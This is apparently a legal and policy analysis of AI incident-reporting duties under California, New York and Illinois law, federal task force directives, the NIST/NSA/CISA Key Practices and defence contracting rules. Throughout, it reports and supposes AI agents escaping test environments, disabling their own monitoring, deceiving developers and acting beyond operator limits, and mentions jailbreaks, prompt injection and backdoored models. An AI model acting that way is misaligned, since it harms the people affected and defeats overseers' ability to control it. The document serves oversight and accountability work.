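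The national security rule is stricter for the digest than for passing reports to other agencies. OES must leave out anything that would compromise national security, public safety, trade secrets or a developer's cybersecurity. The office decides what to leave out and does not have to disclose that it has done so. If the digest contains no incident involving a nerve agent, a reader cannot tell whether none occurred or OES left one out.

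The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the digests will not reveal which developer a report concerns. CalMatters concludes that the public will not know which models pose the threat. But the law covers so few companies that it is hard to give useful detail without identifying the developer. Suppose the law covers six developers and OES reviews two reports in 2027, one about the chlorine leak and one from a company whose model deceived it in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

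| What OES publishes | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
| Two critical safety incidents | Almost nothing. One company or two may be involved, and the harm could range from none to many deaths. |
| One loss of control with two injuries, and one deception | The loss of control is the chlorine leak, if newspapers covered it. The deception could have happened at almost any of the six companies. |
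| The same, with the month of each incident and the type of model | A journalist who knows that only one company was testing that type of model in September can name it. |

The developers can infer more than the public can. The company that reported the deception can subtract its own case from the total of two and conclude that its five competitors had one reportable incident between them. Statistical agencies often deal with this problem by hiding any count below a threshold such as five, but doing so here would hide every count.

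Readers will also learn little about trends from small totals. Suppose incidents occur independently at a steady average of two a year. Under a Poisson distribution, chance alone would produce one incident or none in about 41% of years and three or more in about 32%. A rise from one to three would therefore be weak evidence that AI had become more dangerous. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include expanded incident reporting, which would give OES more incidents to count.

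### Redactions in published safety documents

SB 53 lets developers redact the transparency reports and safety frameworks they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. This rule covers only those published documents, so it does not give developers a right to redact the incident reports they send to OES.

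For each redaction, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Suppose the San Francisco company releases the model from its pathogen test. It could remove the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, and add a note that the missing lines would help someone reproduce the work. If the company had run part of the test for a secret federal programme, even naming the programme might defeat the purpose of the redaction, so the company might explain only that it removed a passage for national security reasons.

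The trade associations objected to this duty, arguing that requiring developers to justify redactions is less effective than not requiring them to disclose sensitive information at all. But without a justification, a reader could not tell whether a company had redacted a laboratory step or something embarrassing. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk adds some protection. A company would probably violate it by redacting the expert-level score and writing that testing had raised no serious concerns.

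No official has to approve a redaction, and California gives its Office of Emergency Services no express right to see the original text. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, so the Attorney General could seek it in a lawsuit during that time. The act does not specify when the five years begin, so a developer that counts from publication could destroy the original while customers are still using the model.

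### What an employee may disclose

An employee may know about an incident that the company never reported. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act's transparency and reporting rules.

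Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection confirms that one of them removed contractors, so outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a model and find its weaknesses) have no protection under SB 53. In the pathogen test, the act probably covers the biologists who graded the model's answers if they are on the company's staff, but it does not cover them if they work for a consultancy.

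Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, but the pathogen test may not have broken any law. A software engineer who finds the results and thinks they are dangerous therefore has much less protection than a member of the safety team.

A covered employee may report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list excludes the press and OES, even though OES receives the incident reports. Staff of the Attorney General's hotline must keep the caller's and the employer's identities confidential during the initial review. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure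 contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

These options are narrower when the information is classified. SB 53 bars employers from retaliating, but it cannot authorise anyone to give classified federal information to a person without clearance, which can be a federal crime. An employee on a classified project could still tell the Attorney General an unclassified fact, for instance that the company missed a reporting deadline. It is safer to report the classified details to a federal official cleared to receive them, such as an agency's inspector general. SB 53 lists federal authorities as recipients, so the employer may not retaliate against the employee for making that report.

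A federal contract could weaken even this protection. SB 53 prohibits agreements that stop covered employees from making these disclosures, but section 5(d), its federal-contract clause, applies to that prohibition too. If a contract required the company to silence its staff, the company could argue that the prohibition did not apply. SB 53's contract clause does not displace the general whistleblower law, which is a separate statute. The employee also cannot cite danger from a lawful federal operation as grounds for disclosure under SB 53, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes it.

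### How New York and Illinois differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see internal-use summaries | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff authorised to know | Staff with a specific need to know |
| Where officials may send incident reports | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
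| Express power to send on internal-use summaries | No | Yes | No |
| National security risks of sending | Must strongly consider | May consider | Must strongly consider |
| First annual report due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Special protection for safety staff | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's law provides for the most sharing within government. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office must consider, among other things, how severe an incident was, whether the risk continues and whether agencies need to coordinate. It must also consider sending reports and summaries to the state attorney general. The text's phrase "other governmental entities" is broad enough to include another state, so New York could send Illinois a report that California has no express power to share. Copies stay exempt from New York's public-records law after the office passes them on,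 but neither that exemption nor California's covers federal records requests.

New York's redaction rules match California's, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. New York has no equivalent of California's employee provisions, though its general whistleblower law still applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts California's employee provisions with New York's registration scheme for developers. Bot Mutiny found in November 2026 that New York had not named any registered company. The Illinois agency, by contrast, must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The list is useful to the public, but it also makes an anonymous incident easier to trace because readers know which companies it could involve.

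Illinois exempted more documents than California did, adding unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers. From 2028, large developers must hire auditors, who may read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require them to read these versions on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Unlike California, Illinois also lets covered employees report to the agency that receives incident reports.

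Drafting errors may leave some documents less secret than lawmakers intended. The Illinois exemption for employee reports refers to reports made under Section 30 of the act, but Section 30 contains general provisions about legal duties, and the employee rules are in Section 20. A court might correct this as an obvious error, or it might read the public-records exemption literally. Until lawmakers fix the reference, an employee's report to the Illinois agency may not be exempt from a records request. New York's exemption for internal-use summaries cites section 1421, although the duty to submit them is in section 1422. The exemption can still reasonably be read to cover the summaries, because section 1421 requires developers to explain how they assess internal-use risk and the summaries describe those assessments.

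## Reporting to US security agencies

As of December 2026, AI developers have no general legal duty to report incidents to a US security agency. But since October the Trump administration has told them to report anyway, and a senior Pentagon official is building a system to receive the reports. A developer that reports an incident to the federal government must still meet its state deadlines, unless the state has accepted a federal standard in place of its own or federal law has overridden state law.

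### The Super Intelligence Force

*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that President Trump formed the Super Intelligence Force, a task force, at the end of September 2026, after a series of breaches by rogue models. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's official name for AI in general. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies.

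The Force took its first action in response to 20 visa applications that an Anthropic test model filed with the State Department. It told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over them. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

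A presidential task force cannot impose a legal duty on private companies without a statute, even though the warning reads like an order. Eastland notes that the Force did not specify the consequences of staying silent. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to a White House account that Stan relays, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The accord that leading developers signed with Trump in September also does little to create a duty, because it is nonbinding, though Trump calls it "morally binding".

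A company would still be unwise to ignore the warning. Days after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission raised the threat of legal action over unsafe AI products, and it can already sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A developer that misled its customers about an incident could face such a suit. But the penalty would be for deception or a dangerous product, and a company that was merely slow to call the Force would probably have broken no federal law.

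The Force assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, to build the reporting system. The system is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and other issues. As described, it would cover many events that the state laws leave out. If police arrested a man who had jailbroken a chatbot to plan a nerve agent attack, the developer could report the jailbreak even though nobody had been hurt. The San Francisco company's pathogen test is a harder case, because its own testers asked the questions and there was no breach, hack or jailbreak. Whether "other issues" includes capability findings depends on how Michael designs the system.

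The design will also determine who reads the reports. An intelligence chief and a Pentagon official are well placed to act on a warning about a weapon, but they are less clearly suited to holding a developer to account, since the Pentagon also buys AI models and could receive reports about products it chose. Unless the system sends copies to a civilian regulator, the government could know about an incident without anyone independent reviewing it.

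### Control incidents and near misses

The day after the Force's first meeting, the national standards institute (NIST), the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them.

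The agencies define a control incident as a significant, "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaches or weakens the rules and safeguards its operator set to keep it on task and under human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but could foreseeably have led to one, or was about to.

Neither definition requires harm. Under the joint document, a control incident "may or may not affect an external party", so an agent that switches off its own monitoring inside a sealed laboratory can qualify. The NSA's press release is less precise, describing control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts". The joint document is the better guide because it contains the full definition.

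Without a harm threshold, the number of reportable events could be very large. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened in the summer of 2026. Whether an event is reportable therefore depends on whether it is serious enough to count as "significant". For now, each company sets its own severity scores, and the agencies list common scores as future work.

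The definition is much narrower than the state laws in another respect. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies' examples of directed actions are those caused by a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, and those caused by a deliberately backdoored model. A terrorist who persuades an AI agent to design a nerve agent dispenser is also directing it, so this would not be a control incident, however many people died.

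The agencies define agents as systems that can act autonomously on their environment, so the definition may not cover a chatbot that only answers a chemist's questions.

| Event | Under the Key Practices | Under the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes from a test, opens a valve at a chemical plant and injures two workers | Control incident | Critical safety incident |
| An agent escapes from a test and hacks a company, with no injuries and little damage | Control incident | Not reportable, unless the agent deceived its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
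| Engineers find an open route out of a test network before any agent uses it | Near miss | Not reportable |
| A terrorist gets expert help from a model and kills 60 people with a nerve agent | Neither | Critical safety incident |
| A foreign spy copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Neither | Not reportable |
| Testers find that a model answers questions about a pathogen at an expert level | Neither | Not reportable |

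Some cases fall between the two categories. Suppose a criminal gang orders an agent to shut down a power company, and the agent also attacks three hospitals that the gang never mentioned. The hospital attacks look uninstructed, but a control incident must also compromise limits that the operator imposed, and the gang may be the operator. If the agent ran on the developer's servers and broke the developer's limits, the developer should treat the hospital attacks as a control incident.

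NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish between a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, and a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem. Leaving out hostile use makes sense because engineers who want to know why agents escape would learn little from reports about ordinary criminals, and government already has procedures for cyberattacks. The case for leaving it out is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, because those procedures do not cover someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a toxin.

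The exclusion also does not reflect a settled federal view that misuse is unimportant. A report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), treats harm from misuse as one kind of AI incident, alongside malfunctions, unintended actions and attacks on AI systems. Hoefer observes that the Force is also looking at hacks and jailbreaks, while the Key Practices focus on models that cross a boundary by themselves.

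### Telling the government, the victims and the public

The last three Key Practices concern reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the document creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with all three agencies.

Under the Key Practices, the developer in the chlorine leak would tell the plant's operator, notify the agencies and eventually publish an account. The state laws require only a report to officials, and do not oblige a developer to tell the victim or the public. The Key Practices go further but are voluntary, so the plant's operator could not enforce any of these steps. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed.

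The agencies also recommend that companies set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel could shorten the delay in a case like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic took about two months to notice, but only if the victim realises that an AI system was involved and knows whose it was.

The choice of agency affects who may read the report later. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers NIST, CISA and the NSA, but another statute lets the NSA withhold almost any information about its activities. A journalist who wants the date of the chlorine leak and the number of people injured would therefore have a better chance of getting them from NIST or CISA. CISA is also the better agency for a developer to call for a quick response to a live cyberattack, because its work includes helping the owners of attacked systems.

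### Protection for companies that report

At a White House meeting on 12 November 2026, a month after the Force's warning, its officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability over cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. They argued that older enforcement standards may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing important information. Eastland, whose account relies on one unnamed official, calls this a turnaround from the earlier threats and says the aim was to get AI companies to report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, describes a discussion of standards for developers and of ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The accounts are compatible, but the second mostly involves victims of AI incidents, who have less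 to fear from a frank report than the company whose model caused the harm.

The recommendation advises agencies on how to use their discretion. If they follow it, a federal regulator might decide not to fine the developer for the chlorine leak. The injured workers could still sue, and California's Attorney General could still seek a penalty for a late state report. A later administration could reverse the policy, perhaps while the government still had the developer's report on file.

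Protection from penalties encourages companies to report incidents only if they must report to receive it. If agencies are lenient with every company, one that hides an incident benefits as much as one that discloses it. Protecting only companies that report promptly would give them a reason to come forward, but it would also let some careless companies escape a fine.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers firmer protection because it is a statute. It shields companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of a cyber threat, such as a software flaw or a sample of malware, if they follow the act's procedures. It also exempts what they share with the government from public-records laws. When the act lapsed in autumn 2025, companies could still share such information but could no longer rely on the liability protections, as Covington's *August September and October 2025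 Cybersecurity Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025) explains.

Congress has since kept the act in force through temporary extensions, and the current one expires in December 2026. A coalition of 35 industry groups asked Congress in November to renew the protections, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators want a ten-year extension and cite AI threats as a reason for urgency.

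Another lapse of the 2015 act would affect only some weapons-related incidents. After the chlorine leak, the developer could use the act to warn CISA and other plants about the valve-control flaw that its agent exploited. The act would protect the developer from a lawsuit over the warning, but not from one over the leak. It would not cover the San Francisco company's pathogen finding, because the finding is not a cyber threat. A company sharing such a finding with the federal government has no comparable protection, whether or not Congress renews the act.

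The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require operators in sectors such as energy and chemicals to report to CISA, within 72 hours, any substantial cyber incident they suffer. The requirement cannot take effect until CISA issues a final rule, which was still awaiting White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Once the requirement applies, the chemical plant might have to report the intrusion into its valves, and CISA could learn from the plant that an agent had escaped before hearing from the agent's developer.

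### How a federal report can replace a state one

California's SB 53 allows a developer to follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, but only after a formal process:

1. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) adopts a regulation that names a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
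2. A developer declares to OES that it intends to comply by following the named document.
3. From then on, the state treats the developer as complying with its incident reporting rules to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard.

OES may designate a document but is not required to. Adopting a regulation in California normally requires public notice and a 45-day comment period, so developers and critics would know about a proposed designation in advance. Until OES adopts such a regulation, a developer gains nothing under SB 53 by declaring that it prefers the federal route.

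The developer makes its declaration once, not after each incident, and the federal standard does not have to require any report to California. If the developer's model later helped someone carry out a chemical attack, the company could report the attack to a federal agency alone, and OES would have no report to review, pass on or count in its yearly digest. The federal standard would also replace the 24-hour warning about imminent danger, because that requirement is in the same part of the act.

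The substitution does not apply to the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, which are in a different part of the law. OES would therefore still receive the San Francisco company's summary of its pathogen finding, which had harmed nobody, but might never receive a report of an attack in which people died.

California keeps some control after the declaration. A developer that fails to meet the federal standard it named violates California's law, so even a voluntary standard would in effect bind any company that chose it. A large developer could face the same penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OES must also withdraw the designation if the standard stops meeting the conditions, for example because an agency weakens it. But the Attorney General would find it hard to prove a violation without access to the federal files, and SB 53 cannot force a federal agency to share them.

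### Would the Key Practices qualify?

The Key Practices are not disqualified by being voluntary, and they might also meet the purpose requirement. The agencies wrote them to help companies deal with AI systems that do not act as intended, and California's list of catastrophic risks includes a model evading its developer's control.

A standard that covered only control incidents would probably not be substantially equivalent to California's law. A developer following it would report the loss of control that caused the chlorine leak and most cases in which an AI agent deceives its developer. It would not report injuries that followed a human spy's theft of model weights, or a nerve agent attack by a terrorist who had asked the model for help. The standard would leave out most deliberate misuse, even though expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is among the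 main dangers that California wrote its law to address.

The Key Practices also cover near misses and escapes that harm nobody, so a developer could argue that they are stricter overall. That is fair as to the number of reports but not their content, because OES would not learn from reports of harmless escapes that someone had used a model to kill people. OES would also have to be satisfied that the practice on notifying government is at least as strict as California's deadlines of 15 days and, for imminent danger, 24 hours. It would then have to decide whether a company can "violate" a recommendation, since the Key Practices often let companies judge what is possible in their circumstances.

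The system Michael is building is a more plausible candidate, because it is supposed to include breaches and jailbreaks. But it could qualify only if the government set out its standards in a law, regulation or guidance document, so a private arrangement between the Pentagon and a few laboratories would not be enough.

New York requires a copy of each federal report. If Michael's office classified the reports, a developer could not lawfully send those copies to the state and so could not use New York's version of the substitution. The Key Practices would probably not qualify in Illinois either, because they only recommend the outside audits that Illinois requires.

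### Federal preemption

Congress can remove state reporting duties even if the federal alternative is not equivalent. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Under section 5(e) of SB 53, the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. This clause changes little, because the Constitution would have the same effect without it. By contrast, the act's federal-contract clause allows an agency and a developer to displace state duties without any new federal law.

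The wording of a federal law would determine how much of the state reporting duty survived. If Congress required developers to report to CISA within 72 hours and did not mention the states, a company could obey both laws, so it would probably have to file both reports. If Congress instead barred states from enforcing any incident reporting rule against AI developers, the state duty would end, even if Congress did not replace it. Secrecy law already overrides part of the state duty, because it keeps classified details out of a report to OES.

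Attempts at broad preemption began before the Force existed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by compelling companies to report information.

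In the part closest to incident reporting, the order directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could replace all three state duties. But an agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and it is doubtful that the commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, has power over what AI developers report.

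An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The free speech argument may be weaker against incident reports than against rules about public statements, because the reports are short, factual and confidential. New York opened its reporting portal eleven months after the order. Developers should plan to meet the deadlines in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027 unless Congress or a court intervenes.

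### Federal bills on incident reporting

In 2024 the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report safety test results, including results on biological weapons. President Trump revoked the executive order behind this requirement on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised a proposed rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

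Members of Congress have proposed several replacements, none of which closely matches the state duties. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which the House science committee approved in 2024, would only have told NIST to study the need for voluntary incident reports, and it expired with that Congress. A newer bill, to which Johnson links, would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks. That body could find out why an AI agent broke into a chemical plant, but someone would first have to report the break-in, and the body would not cover a pathogen test.

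The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes furthest. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations as the state laws. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and give the department information about their models on request. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

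The bill would work better than any of the incident reporting laws for the San Francisco company's pathogen finding, because the department could test the model for dangerous abilities before anyone was hurt. It would be less useful after an attack, because developers would have to answer requests but not volunteer what they had just learned. The bill will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends.

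## What armed forces and their AI suppliers must report

Armed forces and their suppliers have reporting duties of their own, which continue when a civilian AI law excludes a military use. But lawmakers and officials wrote most of these rules for accidents, civilian deaths and stolen data, so an AI failure is usually reportable only if it is also one of those. The law firm Wiley's alert *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) notes that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents. These are the main US rules that might cover one:

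| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Who else may learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military mishap rules | An accident that injures someone or causes damage above a set cost | The armed service's safety office | The public, if the service releases a separate accident report |
| Civilian-casualty law | A US operation that is confirmed or reasonably suspected to have caused civilian casualties | Congress, once a year | The public, through the unclassified part |
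| Cyber clause in defence contracts | A cyber incident that affects a contractor's covered systems or defence information | The Pentagon, within 72 hours | Organisations that the Pentagon chooses to warn |
| Industrial security rules | Loss or suspected compromise of classified information | The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Usually nobody outside government |

Suppose an American army unit tests the drone-image classifier on a range. If the classifier mistakes a bus for a tank and nobody fires, none of these rules clearly applies. If the unit fires and injures the driver, the army must investigate a mishap. If the same thing happens abroad during an operation, the Pentagon may have to count the driver as a civilian casualty.

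The civilian-casualty law, section 1057 of the defence authorisation act for 2018, comes closest to requiring public reports of failed strikes. It calls for the date, place and estimated casualties, but not for disclosure of whether an AI system recommended the target. Congress also gave the law an expiry date, so it may no longer apply.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, mostly regulates weapons before they reach a unit. It requires testing and that humans be able to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) adds in a letter to the Defense Secretary that the procedures keep weapons within geographic limits and make them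 harder for an enemy to manipulate. These rules do not require the Pentagon to tell a civilian regulator when a weapon that passed its review later fails.

Congress learns somewhat more, because a 2024 law requires yearly reports to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees can learn from these reports which weapons exist, but the reports do not list failures.

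The directive also leaves out some of the systems most likely to cause a weapons-related incident. It does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, which Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, said are governed by other policies in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Software that only recommends targets to an officer is also hard to fit under the directive, because it isn't itself a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is.

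The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No update appears to be public as of December 2026. Gallego warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and that an adversary might provoke such an incident to turn a host country against US bases.

### The 2024 framework and its replacement

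Until June 2026, US agencies that used AI in national security systems had a separate framework, published alongside President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the framework prohibited certain uses and set out concrete steps to protect rights and liberties. The group objects that the new National Security Presidential Memorandum gives agencies little information on how to achieve the same protection.

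NSPM-11 rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework is the most obvious example of such guidance, so agencies should treat it as no longer in force.

The new memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, remedying and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. That would include the response to a targeting tool that starts to misread images. The memorandum does not use the term again. It leaves "reporting requirements" to a policy that the White House budget office and a committee on national security systems had to issue by the same September deadline. That policy is supposed to resemble the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, but a classified annex will cover sensitive matters, so some reporting rules may be secret.

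### What suppliers must report

A supplier's firmest reporting duty comes from a standard clause in defence contracts, long known as DFARS 252.204-7012. A contractor must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. The clause defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that compromise an information system or the information on it, or could harm either. The duty applies if the incident affects defence information, a system that handles it, or the contractor's ability to provide support the Pentagon has designated operationally critical.

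This clause covers the theft of a model much better than California's SB 53 does. If a foreign spy copies the weights of a military model from a covered network, the contractor must report the theft even if nobody has been hurt. The clause also doesn't require an outside attacker. If the agent in the chlorine leak had escaped through a system that held defence information, its developer would probably have had to tell the Pentagon as well as the states. But the clause doesn't cover a classifier that misidentifies a bus, however serious the result, because the error doesn't compromise an information system.

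Most other federal agencies have no uniform equivalent, but Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that a pending rule would require contractors to report unauthorised access to "controlled unclassified information" within 72 hours. This category covers sensitive government information that is not classified, such as personal records or weaknesses in a power grid. Lawyers told Starks that the final rule could arrive by the end of 2026.

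An earlier draft allowed only eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. Industry groups still dislike the new deadline, and the Aerospace Industries Association wants 30 days. The US Chamber of Commerce complains that contractors would apparently have to notify a different contact at each agency, which would also make it harder to see a pattern.

The pending rule protects data and does not address how a model behaves. It could therefore cover an AI agent that opens files it had no permission to read, but it would not cover an agent that had permission and used the files to plan an attack.

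The defence authorisation act for 2026 will probably add duties specific to AI. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to build it into its contract rules and contractor certification scheme, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI*. The framework will cover incident reporting, tampering and theft, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. Because it is a framework for cyber and physical security, it may require reports of a poisoned data set but not of a model that performs badly when no one has tampered with it.

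Section 1533 of the same act sets up a team to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. The team might find recurring faults, but because its work is a review, a supplier would have to report an urgent problem some other way.

### The incident programmes before Congress

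Congress was still working on the defence bill for 2027 in early December 2026, and both chambers' armed services committees had considered an incident programme for military AI. The more detailed text is in a May 2026 draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would require prompt reports to a single Pentagon official whenever an AI system:

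- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades performance in real or realistic conditions
- could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

The last item is a near miss, so the bus on the test range would probably count. The official would also receive reports of exploitable weaknesses. If a problem needed a department-wide response, someone would have to check that the corrective measures were in place before the system returned to use.

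The Pentagon could not punish contractors or subcontractors for reporting in good faith. Wiley points out that this protection may be limited, because it covers only punishment "on the basis of that report alone". A contracting officer could still act on the fault the report described. The firm also finds it unclear who would have to report, and suggests that suppliers may become reluctant to share unfinished models with the government.

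Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the version of the bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also require military AI systems to keep records of how they selected targets, which would make later investigations easier.

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report stolen weights, foreign infiltration, poisoned data or a compromised supply chain within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior", which includes new capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons. The San Francisco company would therefore have to report its pathogen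 finding if it supplied the model to the Pentagon, even though nobody had been harmed.

Reports under Gillibrand's bill would go to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, currently Emil Michael, and from there to the contracting officer, the NSA's AI security centre and several other offices. The two armed services committees would receive notice within seven days. The House draft would give the committees only a yearly report, mostly unclassified, with totals and trends. None of the three proposals expressly requires the Pentagon to tell a state or foreign regulator. But Gillibrand's bill would leave a supplier's other reporting duties intact, so reporting to the Pentagon would not excuse a company from reporting to OES.

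### How classification limits a supplier

An employee with a security clearance may disclose classified information only to someone who has a suitable clearance, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and needs the information for official work. A state emergency official usually fails to meet at least one of these conditions, and a European regulator almost certainly lacks a suitable clearance. The employee remains bound by these restrictions after leaving the project or the company.

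An employee can generally still disclose unclassified facts, such as the date of an incident, but it isn't always obvious which facts are unclassified. On a secret programme, the customer's name or the existence of the contract may be classified, and several unclassified facts can become classified when combined. The supplier should ask the agency's classification officer to check a draft report.

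US export-control law can require a licence before a company sends technical data about weapons abroad, even if none of the data is classified. A supplier that must report to the EU's AI Office may therefore need a US licence to share details that it could lawfully give to California without one.

For most subjects, the government cannot classify private work. The executive order on classified information covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The San Francisco company ran its pathogen test with its own staff and money, so the result is not classified merely because it is dangerous. The result could be classified if the company ran the same test under a government contract.

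Nuclear weapons are the exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data or whether an official has marked it classified, so lawyers often call such information "born secret". On a literal reading, if a company's AI model outputs a correct step in designing a warhead that the government has not declassified, that output is immediately Restricted Data.

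It is unclear how far this doctrine applies to private work. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on the doctrine.

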